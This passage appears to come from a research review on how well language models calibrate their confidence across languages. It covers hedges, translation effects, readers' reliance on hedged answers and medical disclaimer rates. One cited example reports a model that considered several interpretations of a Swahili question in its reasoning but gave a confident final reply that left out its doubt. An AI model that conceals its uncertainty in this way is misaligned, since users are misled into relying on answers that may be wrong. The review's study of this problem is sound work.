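In multiple-choice tests, Terranova and colleagues found that token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated answers, doubt expressed in words, and stated percentages. The models tended to give percentages in multiples of five. Some also gave less than 25% confidence in an answer chosen from four options, even though the best of four should have at least a 25% chance of being correct.

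Asking the model to state its confidence seemed to worsen its calibration. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities averaged 0.11 when the model gave only a letter, but 0.28 when it had to add an expression of confidence after seeing five examples. The examples may be part of the reason. In one, the right answer to an easy question about treating allergies came with the words "with very little confidence". A model that copied this pattern would hedge regardless of how hard the question was.

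Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, improved the calibration of stated percentages and worded doubt, probably because a model must follow the instruction to give a usable percentage or phrase. It worsened the calibration of token probabilities and repeated answers, although it made them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A developer could therefore improve what users see while making the internal signal less trustworthy.

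*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that instruction tuning could significantly raise a model's confidence even in languages with little text, based on two tests covering 29 and 42 languages. Unless accuracy rises too, the model becomes more overconfident.

The ranking of methods changed when Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options. They gave five instruction-tuned models of 8 to 12 billion parameters 500 questions per language, and measured internal confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer. Doubt expressed in words now had the lower expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.490 against 0.537 for the internal measure. This is likely because average token probability mostly reflects how predictable the wording is, and a fluent sentence with a wrong date can contain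 many highly probable words.

Doubt expressed in words still separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.564. Only a quarter of the answers were right. Some of that low accuracy may come from the test, since questions that begin "Which of the following" are hard to answer without the options. Another model also graded the answers, and its scores agreed only loosely with a simple count of shared words.

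Other studies rank the methods differently. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found that doubt expressed in words was less well calibrated than numerical scores on open-ended questions. According to Terranova and colleagues, *Revisiting uncertainty estimation and calibration of large language models*, which covered 80 models, found that words often did better than numbers. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three models that write out their reasoning before answering. In these models, stated confidence worked better than agreement among repeated answers, and combining the two worked best.

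Model size may explain much of the disagreement. Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, compared nine methods of estimating uncertainty in 22 languages and found that token probabilities worked best in smaller models and stated confidence in larger ones. The smallest models in Terranova and colleagues' study may have had little skill at putting a percentage on an answer, so its ranking of methods is a poor basis for choosing one for a frontier assistant.

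### Is it only lower accuracy?

Models usually make more mistakes outside English, which worsens calibration unless their confidence falls too. If confidence stays at 80% while accuracy falls from 80% to 65%, the expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to 0.15. The drop in accuracy causes this increase, but the model is still miscalibrated, because a well-calibrated model would have lowered its confidence to 65%. A more informative test is whether calibration would still differ between languages if accuracy were the same.

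Terranova and colleagues tested this with a regression, which statistically separates several influences on a result. They first predicted ECE from language, model and method, then added accuracy. Accuracy explained a further 13% of the variation in ECE, but language remained a significant predictor (p ≈ 0.0000003).

Accuracy mattered most when models stated their confidence as percentages, but language remained a strong predictor of doubt expressed in words. Some of that language effect may come from how native speakers rated the phrases, since the researchers used those ratings to convert phrases into numbers. A model could choose equivalent phrases in Italian and Japanese and get different scores because the raters interpreted them differently.

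Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, ran a cleaner test on ten open-weight models in six languages. They showed each model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and took the probability of the word "True" as the model's confidence. They then changed only the language of the request to judge the answer. Accuracy stayed the same because the answers did, but expected calibration error (ECE) still shifted by up to 0.04. French requests gave the lowest ECE on all three question sets, and Korean or Chinese requests gave the highest.

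The language of the request could greatly change a model's confidence in a single answer. One model's confidence in a correct French answer was 1.00 when the request was in English or French and below 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. Yeom and colleagues kept the words "True" and "False" in English throughout, and mixing languages may have caused some of these swings. The average shift was small compared with the models' overall expected calibration error (ECE), which ranged from 0.27 to 0.37.

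*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of the usual shortfall more clearly. It studies decision models, which return a probability for each option in a list so that other software can act on those probabilities. A company might use one to decide whether a message is harmful. The study tested 25 open-weight models of 26 to 57 billion parameters in 14 languages, comparing each language with English on the same questions.

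| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy above the English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| French | −1.8 | −0.9 | 93.5% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |
| Average of 13 languages | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

On average, confidence fell about half as much as accuracy. The last column shows how this affects a confidence threshold set in English. Du and colleagues chose a threshold for each model so that 95% of the English answers above it were right, then used the same threshold in the other languages. In Tamil, only 90% of the answers above it were right, which is twice the English error rate.

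Lower accuracy does not always lead to this overconfidence. On reasoning questions, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points, while on knowledge questions accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by only 3.3. Models built on the same base model also lost similar amounts of accuracy outside English, but they differed much more in how closely their drop in confidence matched that loss. Further training by the developer can apparently change confidence without changing accuracy much.

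Rescaling the probabilities only partly fixes the problem. Du and colleagues did this using 500 questions with known answers in each language, which cut the ECE from 0.041 to 0.029. But AUROC averaged 0.867 outside English and 0.889 in English, and rescaling cannot fix that difference. These models had both kinds of problem, unlike the Swahili answers in the invented example.

Bad translations may account for some of the overconfidence researchers measure. Yeom and colleagues checked a sample from MMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test translated by professionals, and found major defects in up to 10 of 24 items in Chinese and Hindi, against 2 of 24 in English. In some items, a fraction had turned into a date. A model may interpret a question as intended and confidently pick the right option, but be marked wrong because the translated options are wrong.

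Du and colleagues gave their models the same questions in two translations, one by people and one by a language model. The models did better on the machine version in all 23 comparisons, and they were also less overconfident on it. A company that tests its assistant only on machine-translated questions could therefore underestimate how overconfident the assistant will be with users.

Overall, lower accuracy accounts for part of the calibration gap but not all of it. Better information may already exist inside the models. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) confirmed poorer calibration outside English across six model families and more than 100 languages. A model processes text in a series of layers, and the study found that some of the later middle layers gave a better signal of confidence than the last one, which determines the output. (*Shared Doubt* (2026) looks at whether such estimates carry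 over from one language to another.)

### Letting the model reason in English

Alfarano and colleagues improved confidence estimates without retraining by leaving the questions in low-resource languages but telling the models to reason in English. The estimates became substantially better at showing when a model should decline to answer, and the gap between low- and high-resource languages closed. They conclude that models mostly understand the questions, and that the problem arises when the models have to write in a low-resource language.

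*Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that was unsure what a Swahili question meant. It considered several interpretations in its written reasoning, but its final reply confidently gave a solution and didn't mention the doubt. Reasoning in English would not necessarily have helped, because the model had trouble understanding the Swahili.

The example also shows how a good internal estimate can fail to reach the user. An assistant that reasons in English and reaches 60% confidence still has to convey this to a Swahili speaker in words she will read as 60%. If it leaves out the doubt, she may rely on the answer too much. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) found a high risk of such overreliance in all five languages it studied.

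### What is known about frontier assistants

The larger commercial models can be much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 was. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.067, Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.069 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.086. These companies have since released newer models. Small commercial models can still be badly calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, had an ECE of 0.344. The published results do not separate languages, so they don't show whether the better models are equally well calibrated in Swahili.

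*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on commercial models in many languages. The researchers tested three services, including OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, that return a probability for each option in a list. Each service sorted 1,000 requests to a voice assistant by purpose in each of 51 languages. The researchers then imagined a company that lets the software act when its confidence is at least 90% and sends all other requests to a person.

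One request was "hey siri what's the time". The OpenAI model recognised it correctly in English, Swahili and Javanese, but its confidence was 98%, 52% and 30% respectively. The English speaker would get an immediate answer, while the other two would have to wait for a person. Overall, the model's confidence cleared the threshold on 59% of English requests, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones.

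This did not show up in the expected calibration error (ECE). The OpenAI model's ECE was 0.040 in English and ranged from 0.022 to 0.057 across all the languages, and no language differed detectably from English. Good calibration doesn't require equal confidence, because a model that makes more mistakes in Javanese than in English should be less sure of its Javanese answers.

Lower accuracy again explained only part of the difference. Yao and colleagues recalculated the results as if 75% of answers were correct in every language, and English requests still cleared the threshold 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points more often than the average for other languages. Translation from English did not fully explain the difference either. When speakers of 16 African languages wrote new requests in their own languages, the English translations cleared the threshold far more often than the originals, even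 when the services had interpreted both correctly.

This result and the overconfidence that Du and colleagues found outside English can both be true, although they seem to conflict. If confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, some right answers will get too little confidence and some wrong ones too much. The task also matters. On voice requests, at most 8.2% of the answers above the threshold were wrong in any language. When the OpenAI model judged whether one sentence follows from another, up to 29% were wrong, with the highest rate in Urdu. Du and colleagues also found their largest loss of accuracy on that kind of question.

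Translating the voice requests into English before sending them nearly removed the difference at the 90% threshold. On requests that a service understood in both languages, the English advantage fell from 8.6–11.7 points to 0.8–1.4 points. A larger gap remained when the researchers set a separate threshold for each language, aiming for 5% errors. English then led the average for other languages by 6.7–13.7 points after translation, compared with 17.3–18.9 points before.

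These services choose from a list, so even the newest results don't show how a chat assistant expresses uncertainty in words. Terranova and colleagues tested this, but only in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models were better calibrated in their tests, which suggests that frontier assistants may do better, but it doesn't show that they do equally well in every language.

The problem would be less serious on familiar kinds of question if accuracy differed little between languages. Claude Fable 5.2's score in Yoruba on Global-MMLU is 98.5% of its English score. If it were right 90% of the time in English (an invented figure) and stated the same confidence in both languages, it would be only about 1.4 points more overconfident in Yoruba. The difference could be much larger on harder questions or on subjects that Yoruba texts rarely cover.

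Multiple-choice tests also leave out the problem of working out which claims a hedge covers, which comes up in almost every real reply. An answer about a child's fever may contain a dose, an interval, a daily maximum and a warning, with a single "I think" somewhere among them. Researchers have to decide which of these four claims the "I think" covers before they can compare it with accuracy, and that may depend on the grammar of the language.

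## How readers of different languages understand hedges, and what translation changes

A hedge is useful only if it makes readers more careful. Even if a model's hedges matched its accuracy perfectly, they could still mislead readers who take "I think" as politeness. Translation adds another risk because it can change how much doubt a phrase expresses.

Rathi and colleagues studied both the expressions that models produce and how readers respond to them. They used three models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1.

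### What the models wrote in five languages

The researchers gave each model 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each prompt began with ten worked examples, five expressing certainty and five expressing doubt, so that the model would express certainty or doubt in its own answer. Fluent speakers then rated the certainty of GPT-4o's phrases from 1 to 7, and the researchers sorted them into weak, moderate and strong.

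GPT-4o's wording varied widely between languages. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions were weak, compared with 9% in French and 4% in English. Strengtheners made up 42% of its expressions in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. These differences broadly fit linguists' findings on how people write in these languages.

Some of the Japanese hedging comes from how the raters sorted the phrases. The Japanese raters put *da to omou* ("I think it's") in the weak group, while the French and German raters put the closest equivalents, *je pense que c'est* and *ich denke, dass es … ist*, in the moderate group. The phrase is very common in Japanese, so the model would look much less hesitant in that language if the raters had counted it as moderate.

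Models also attached strengtheners (expressions of certainty) to many wrong answers. The share of GPT-4o's answers with strengtheners that were wrong, its overconfidence rate, was 11% in English, 15–16% in French, German and Japanese, and 18% in Mandarin. Its baseline error rate on the English questions was 19%, so its English answers were more likely to be right when they included a strengthener. The Llama models were about as accurate with a strengthener as without one.

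The worst result, a rate of 77% for the smaller Llama model in German, is doubtful. That model got only 23% of the German questions right, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Both Llama models also did better in Japanese than in German, although Meta officially supports German and not Japanese. Something about the German test probably interfered with their answers.

GPT-4o often answered without the requested expression of confidence. It followed the format in 77% of Japanese attempts but only 29% of English ones, and the researchers dropped the rest. The English figures therefore describe a minority of its answers, which may not be typical. Outside such experiments, models rarely express confidence unless asked, and Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on answers with strengtheners.

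### What readers did with the answers

To measure reliance, the researchers recruited 45 people fluent in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models had produced too few hedges in it.

Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in each language, such as "What is the capital of Malawi?" Each question appeared above the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely", with the answer missing. The person then chose whether to use the AI's response or look up the answer later. Since nobody could judge the AI's answer, the choice depended mostly on the opening words.

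Rathi and colleagues combined these choices with the models' errors to estimate how often a reader would accept a wrong answer that contains a strengthener:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{reader relies} \mid \text{strengthener}) \times P(\text{answer wrong} \mid \text{strengthener}).$$

For GPT-4o in English, that is 66.34% × 11.26% = 7.47%. In Japanese, it is 78.91% × 14.85% = 11.72%.

| Language | Reliance on strengtheners | GPT-4o's overconfidence rate | Risk |
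|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.34% | 11.26% | 7.47% |
| French | 54.54% | 15.97% | 8.71% |
| German | 61.90% | 15.42% | 9.55% |
| Japanese | 78.91% | 14.85% | 11.72% |

Out of 1,000 answers with a strengthener, readers would accept about 75 wrong ones in English and 117 in Japanese. More than half of this gap comes from GPT-4o making more confident mistakes in Japanese. If Japanese readers had relied on strengtheners only as often as English readers did, they would still have accepted wrong answers 9.85% of the time. French readers were the least trusting, but GPT-4o made so many more confident mistakes in French than in English that they would still accept more wrong answers than English readers.

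The 66.34% for English averages all three bilingual groups, so part of the gap between English and Japanese could come from differences between the people rather than the languages. The researchers also compared each group's choices in its two languages. The Japanese group relied on weak, moderate and strong expressions more in Japanese than in English. The German group relied on strengtheners slightly less in German than in English, and the French group treated the expressions much the same in both languages.

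Many of these people were presumably reading English as a second language, which might have made English phrases seem less forceful. That alone wouldn't explain why the Japanese and German groups moved in opposite directions.

### Why more hedging did not protect Japanese readers

GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues argue that this did not make Japanese readers safer, because they gave the hedges less weight. When writers hedge nearly everything, a hedge gives readers little information about any particular sentence, and they reasonably learn to disregard it.

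An example with partly invented figures shows how this can cancel the benefit. Suppose that out of 100 wrong answers in each language, 5 contain a hedge in English and 60 do in Japanese, leaving 95 and 40 unhedged. Suppose also that readers accept unhedged answers at the rates measured for strengtheners, about 66% in English and 79% in Japanese.

If English readers accept 20% of hedged answers, they accept about 64 wrong answers in all. If Japanese readers also accepted 20%, they would accept about 44 wrong answers, so the extra hedging would protect them. But if they accept 50%, the total rises to about 62, nearly the same as in English.

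The real size of the effect is less clear. The published risk figures cover only answers with strengtheners, so they leave out the hedged answers that make up most of GPT-4o's Japanese output. A complete figure would add up the risk for every kind of expression $m$:

$$\text{total risk} = \sum_m P(m)\,P(\text{relies} \mid m)\,P(\text{wrong} \mid m).$$

In English, 42% of expressions were strengtheners, and they led to about 3.1 accepted errors per 100 answers. The risk from strengtheners alone could even be lower in Japanese, if they made up less than about 27% of expressions. Rathi and colleagues show convincingly that Japanese readers discounted hedges, but not that this cancelled the whole benefit of hedging more often.

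The formula also combines rates from different kinds of question, since errors were measured on school and university subjects and reliance on geography trivia. The reliance test used only five strong phrases per language, so one especially forceful Japanese phrase could have raised the average.

### How confident does the phrase sound?

Another way to study readers is to ask them what a phrase means. Terranova and colleagues had native speakers rate 560 expressions in seven languages, then used the ratings to turn doubt expressed in words into numbers for their calibration tests. GPT-5 mini wrote the expressions, 80 in each language, at four levels of confidence. For each expression, between seven and ten native speakers gave the lowest and highest chance of being correct that the AI seemed to assign to its own answer.

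The average range was 47–69% in Italian and 34–60% in Japanese, with English in between at 39–61%. The midpoint was about 11 points higher in Italian than in Japanese. The languages differed most at the extremes. Italian and Hindi speakers gave relatively high ratings to the least confident phrases, and Japanese speakers gave relatively low ratings to the most confident ones.

Terranova and colleagues treat these gaps as evidence of linguistic and cultural differences in interpretation. They may be, but GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases separately in each language, so the Italian phrases may be stronger. If the model wrote "it's probably B" in Italian where it wrote "it may be B" in Japanese, the Italian ratings would be higher even if both groups read every phrase the same way. The average rating reflects both the model's choice of words and the readers' interpretation, and the ratings alone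 can't separate the two.

The researchers also removed raters who failed an attention check, for instance by giving a very confident phrase a minimum below 40%. This is a sensible way to catch careless raters, but it could also remove someone who sincerely reads a phrase differently. Three of the ten Hindi raters failed, so removing them could have shifted the Hindi average.

People who share a language can also disagree about what a hedge means. For 20 of the 80 Japanese phrases, the raters' ranges fell into two groups that didn't overlap, compared with 11 in English and one in Chinese. In most cases one rater had given an unusual answer, but eight of the Japanese phrases divided the raters more evenly. Some of these eight contained two hedges, such as a phrase meaning "I can't say for certain, but it may be A." Some raters took this phrase to express almost no confidence, and others low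 to moderate confidence. Adding a second hedge may therefore make a reply less clear to Japanese readers without making all of them more careful.

### What happened when accountants read translated doubt

Accountants have studied this problem for decades because their rules depend on words like "probable". Davidson and Chrisman (1994) studied how expressions of uncertainty are translated in Canada's accounting and auditing standards. The body that sets international standards works in English, and Evans argues in *The darkening glass* (2011) that the standards' success depends as much on the quality of the translations as on the standards themselves.

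Doupnik and Richter, in *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, separated the effect of translation from differences in how readers interpret the same words. They asked American accountants to give probabilities for English terms from accounting standards. One group of German-speaking accountants rated the same English terms, and another rated the official German translations. Translation can't explain a difference between the Americans and the German speakers who rated the English terms, but it is a likely cause of any difference between the two German-speaking groups.

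American readers put "virtually certain" at 91.75% on average. German speakers who read the English phrase put it at 86.24%, and those who read the German translation, *so gut wie sicher*, put it at 91.87%. Doupnik and Richter explain that two effects cancelled out. German speakers took the English phrase to be weaker than Americans did, but they took the translation to be stronger than the English phrase. A literal equivalent that German readers placed at 86% would have looked more faithful but conveyed less certainty than the English phrase conveys to Americans.

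This supports the idea that a translated hedge should be judged by its effect on readers. But most of the terms didn't balance so neatly. Of eight significant differences between the American and German readings, six came from how the groups read the same English terms, one from translation and one from both.

Doupnik and Richter call the difference in how people read the same English term a culture effect. For extreme terms, the difference may partly come from reading a foreign language, since people may hesitate to give a foreign phrase a probability near 0 or 100% even when they would readily do so for its equivalent in their own language. In their sample of 31 German speakers who rated both the English and German terms, eight pairs differed significantly, and the German term got the more extreme probability in all eight.

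Surveying the same people in both languages removes differences between people, but one person can still interpret the same term differently at different times. Blum, Thérond and colleagues (2019), in *New developments in language issues in accounting regulation*, surveyed the same participants in French and English and found that their interpretations of likelihood terms varied. Interpretations also varied in a control survey that used only one language. A study of AI hedges needs a similar control, because someone who reads "probably" as 70% in English and 65% in French might also give two different answers in English a week apart.

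### How human translators change the amount of doubt

The accounting studies start with existing translations, but translators also have to decide whether to keep a hedge at all. In *To hedge or not to hedge*, Kranich (2011) compared popular science articles written in English, their German translations, and articles written in German. The English originals used words like "might" and "perhaps" much more often than the articles written in German. English writers particularly favoured expressions of mere possibility, while German writers preferred expressions of high probability, such as "probably".

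The German translations fell between English and German habits of hedging, because the translators had only partly adapted the articles. Removing a "perhaps" can be right if the English writer was only being polite, but it is a mistake if the writer was unsure, and the sentence alone may not show which.

Kranich and Bicsár (2012), in *These forecasts may be substantially different from actual results*, describe hedges that express uncertainty and hedges that soften a claim for the reader. A company that says growth "is likely to" slow next year is hedging because it can't know the future. A website that says people who repeatedly try and fail to stop drinking "may have a problem with alcohol" is probably hedging to avoid putting them off, since the description leaves little doubt.

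Kranich and Bicsár found that translated letters to shareholders followed German habits much more closely than the popular science translations had. So even human translators working between the same two languages don't always treat hedges the same way. A model trained on translated text would have seen both approaches, along with a good deal of German that still carried some English hedging.

### From "might" to "will"

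Machine translation can turn a possibility into a prediction by changing one word. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022), a test of programs that score translations, includes a German sentence in which a new rule *könnte* ("could") end a certain freedom. A correct English translation uses "could end", while the incorrect one uses "will end".

The test shows whether a scoring program rates the correct version higher. Developers use such programs to choose between translation systems, so if a program gives both versions the same score, the scores give developers no reason to fix the error. Simple scores that count shared words are badly suited to detecting these errors. If the reference translation contains "might end", then "could end" and "will end" each differ from it by one word and are penalized equally, even though "will" changes the meaning much more.

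*ACES* (2023) reports how older and newer programs that rate translations did on mistranslations of all kinds, not only those involving doubt. Results range from −1 to 1, and a negative result means that the program tended to prefer the wrong translation. BLEU, a popular program that matches words, got −0.227. CometKiwi, which uses a neural network to compare the translation directly with the original, got 0.614. chrF got 0.162. Mukherjee and colleagues used a close relative of it, chrF++, so their translation results could hide many lost hedges.

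*ACES* doesn't show how often translation systems make this error, because Amrhein and colleagues wrote the wrong versions by hand. Most of the correct versions came from Google Translate with some editing, which suggests that even a 2022 system could often preserve the uncertainty when translating from German to English. There is little direct evidence on how well the language models of 2025 and 2026 do this, and results for German wouldn't reliably predict results for languages with less text available.

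The consequences for self-description are easy to see in a single sentence. Suppose an assistant writes in English, "I may be able to work out the dose", and a program translates it for a German-speaking parent. Any of these versions would be fluent:

| German version | Literal meaning |
|---|---|
| *Ich kann die Dosis möglicherweise berechnen.* | I can possibly work out the dose. |
| *Ich kann die Dosis wahrscheinlich berechnen.* | I can probably work out the dose. |
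| *Ich kann die Dosis berechnen.* | I can work out the dose. |

The first keeps the doubt. The second replaces possibility with probability, the kind of expression German writers favoured in Kranich's articles. It sounds natural but makes a stronger claim. The third omits one adverb and becomes a plain claim of ability.

This loss is easy to miss in German because *kann* can express both ability and possibility. *Ich kann mich irren* means "I may be wrong", so a translator might think *kann* already covers the "may" in the English sentence. In the third version, though, a parent will almost certainly read *kann* as "am able to".

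The assistant is no better at working out doses, but the German parent now has less reason to check. The mistake can also spread to other languages. If another program translates the third version into Turkish, even a perfect translation will contain no doubt, because the German has none.

### When "I know how" means something different

A claim of ability can change meaning even when the translation is correct. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier experiment by Mizumoto with English and Japanese speakers. In one story, a person has never skied but has learned about it from textbooks and videos. 19% of English speakers said this person knows how to ski, compared with 68% of Japanese speakers.

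The result reversed in a second story, in which someone gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without training. 79% of English speakers agreed that the person knows how to sing well, but only 17% of Japanese speakers did. A general tendency to say yes in one language can't explain both results.

Mizumoto and colleagues think the two languages have different concepts. The English phrase seems to depend on whether a person can do the thing. The Japanese phrase is closer to knowing the way one ought to do it, which a person can learn from a book. DeepL and ChatGPT still consistently translated the ordinary phrases into each other, and two professional translators had checked the versions in the original experiment. A true English sentence can therefore become false when it is correctly translated into Japanese.

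Language models are in much the same position as the person who has only read about skiing. If an assistant says "I know how to treat a fever", English speakers may expect it to be able to give good treatment advice, while Japanese speakers may take the literal translation to mean only that it has learned the right procedure. The experiment was about people, not AI, so this is a guess. But a model that has read first-aid manuals and still makes mistakes about a particular child fits the second meaning much better than the first.

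The researchers also gave the stories to four chatbots in 2024. Microsoft's Copilot came closest to the human pattern. In five attempts in each language, it always answered in Japanese that the skier knew how to ski, and never did in English. For the singer, its answers were reversed. But when the story was about swimming, it answered no in both languages.

ChatGPT and Claude 3 Opus answered no nearly every time in both languages. They were more consistent than Copilot, but they often disagreed with speakers of those languages. Copilot and ChatGPT ran on the same model, GPT-4o, so Mizumoto and colleagues attribute the difference between them to choices Microsoft and OpenAI made in later training. Hidden instructions in the two products could also have caused it. Five attempts are too few to show small differences.

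A developer can avoid most of this ambiguity by having the model describe the results it gets. For example, the model could say, "I often get doses wrong when I don't know the child's weight." Readers can understand that limit without having to decide what counts as "knowing how" to do something.

### Local habits or equal force?

Mizumoto and colleagues distinguish two goals for a multilingual model. Cross-linguistic consistency means making the same judgment in every language, while what they call folk consistency means using words as the speakers of each language do. A model can't satisfy both in the ski story, and the researchers leave open which should take priority.

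Developers face a similar choice about whether a Japanese reply should hedge as often as Japanese writers usually do or only when the model has reason for doubt. The first approach sounds natural and has other advantages. Kranich and Bicsár cite an experiment in which hedged texts made readers more open to controversial ideas and made the author seem warmer. But when the hedging seemed excessive, readers began to doubt the author's competence.

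Languages probably differ in how much hedging is excessive. A literal translation of a cautious English reply might sound evasive in German, and a German reply translated into English might sound too certain. Kranich and Bicsár quote a 1987 remark by a financial specialist who received German reports that said "they will do this they will do that". The specialist added, "we soften all that".

The argument for giving hedges equal force across languages is that readers need them to make decisions. A hedge that appears in nearly every reply can't help a parent decide whether to check a dose. If a model follows local habit and hedges its right answers as often as its wrong ones, readers have good reason to ignore the hedges. Copying the way people write in a language can therefore make a model's hedges less informative, even when each sentence sounds normal.

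Rathi and colleagues want developers to adapt expressions of doubt to each language, but they don't suggest that copying a language's usual mix of hedges is enough. GPT-4o already did that fairly well in Japanese. The researchers also worry that training will spread English habits of overconfidence to other languages.

The two aims conflict less if the model can express politeness and doubt in different words. A Japanese reply can keep the customary "I think" and add, "I don't know your child's weight, so please confirm the dose with a pharmacist." Few readers would mistake the second part for politeness. Similarly, Doupnik and Richter suggest that truly uniform accounting standards may have to avoid vague expressions of uncertainty. Percentages would be more precise if the model could produce good ones, but the smaller models that Terranova and colleagues tested were worse calibrated with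 percentages than with words.

It is also hard to define when hedges in two languages are equally strong, because readers of the same language disagree about how much certainty a hedge conveys. Doupnik and Richter found that even among American accountants, the probabilities assigned to a single term had a standard deviation of about 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the term. A developer can therefore aim only for the same average effect on readers in two languages.

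Different measures can even lead to opposite corrections. In the ratings that Terranova and colleagues collected, very confident phrases sounded less confident in Japanese than in most other languages, which would be a reason to strengthen them. But in the experiment by Rathi and colleagues, readers relied on strengtheners more in Japanese than in English, which would be a reason to weaken them.

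Both findings can be true. The phrases and readers were different, and people can think an AI sounds only fairly sure and still use its answer. Reliance matters more for safety than how sure the AI sounds, so a developer would do better to measure reliance. The test questions should resemble the ones users ask, because someone who would accept an AI's word on the capital of Malawi might still check a child's dose of medicine.

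## Caveats and disclaimers in open-ended answers

Most of the experiments on confidence told models to choose from a list or to state how sure they were, which users seldom do. When a parent types "How much paracetamol can I give a two-year-old?", any warning in the reply is unprompted. An audit of open-ended answers counts the caveats in replies to ordinary questions like this one. It comes closer to what users see than a test with fixed options, but it is harder to score because researchers must first decide what counts as a caveat.

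### Three kinds of caveat

A disclaimer describes the model ("I am an AI, not a doctor"). A referral names someone the user should ask ("see a pharmacist"). A scope caveat describes the information ("this may be out of date, and the rules differ between countries").

A disclaimer is equally true in every language, so a model that gives it in English should also give it in Swahili. But referrals and scope caveats should depend on where the user is, because medical practice varies. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) gives the example of osteoporosis. The American guideline combines bone density with a risk tool of about ten variables, while German-speaking countries use a tool with more than fifty. An answer that follows one guideline needs a scope caveat for a reader whose doctor follows the other.

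Bui and colleagues also asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether medical answers should stay the same across languages or adapt to culture. Anthropologists favoured adaptation, while doctors and language technology researchers were divided. Some of the division may be due to the broad question, since someone could reasonably want the same disclaimer everywhere but a different referral in each country.

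Studies also count caveats differently. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) would not count "Please check the dose with your doctor" as a disclaimer, because it does not mention the model's own limits. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts referrals like this and statements about the model's limits on one scale, but treats specific advice, such as seeking care if a fever passes 38.5°C, as useful information. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even in one language.

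### How often models disclaim in English

Sharma and colleagues asked 17 models 500 common patient questions, three times each. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

A single model can dominate these averages. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, and if the 2024 average weights its nine models equally, Gemini accounts for more than six of its 7.5 percentage points. The overall decline is still convincing because it also appears within one company's models. OpenAI's rate fell from 26.3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% with GPT-4 and zero with GPT-4.5.

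Disclaimer rates also varied by topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety. Even in 2022, someone asking about a dose would hardly ever have seen one.

Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, provide a newer baseline for mental health. They described 19 cases to 41 models from the viewpoint of a clinician, a caregiver and a patient, and collected 35,055 answers. A model judge found a disclaimer in 11% of them and a referral to a professional in 85%. The 11% does not mean that disclaimers are coming back, because mental health also drew more disclaimers than most topics in the earlier study by Sharma and colleagues, and the newer study includes several companies that the earlier one did not test.

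The referral figure is less certain than the disclaimer figure. In a sample of 200 answers, human coders found referrals in 74%, while the judge found them in 85%. Two human coders agreed about referrals only 77% of the time, compared with 93% for disclaimers, so a ten-point gap in referrals between two languages could easily come from disagreement between coders.

### Why the choice of model can hide the effect of language

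Models varied widely around these averages. The table shows how often some of them included each kind of caveat when the prompt came from a patient.

| Model | Refers to a professional | Disclaims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 100% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
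| Mistral Small 4 | 62% | 1% |

If researchers collected English answers from Qwen 3.5 Plus and, some months later, Swahili answers from Qwen 3.8 Max, the disclaimer rate could drop by 87 points without language having any effect. The same could happen in a product that sends different languages to different models.

Averages pooled across models are as misleading here as they were for makers' names. If nine models never add disclaimers and a tenth adds them to 90% of its English answers and 45% of its Turkish ones, the average falls from 9% in English to 4.5% in Turkish because of that one model.

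Many models also disclaim so rarely in English that a drop in another language would be hard to detect. Flathers and colleagues found 21 models with rates below 2%. If a model disclaims in 17 of 855 English answers and 9 of 855 Swahili ones, the Swahili rate is roughly half the English rate, but chance could produce a difference of that size.

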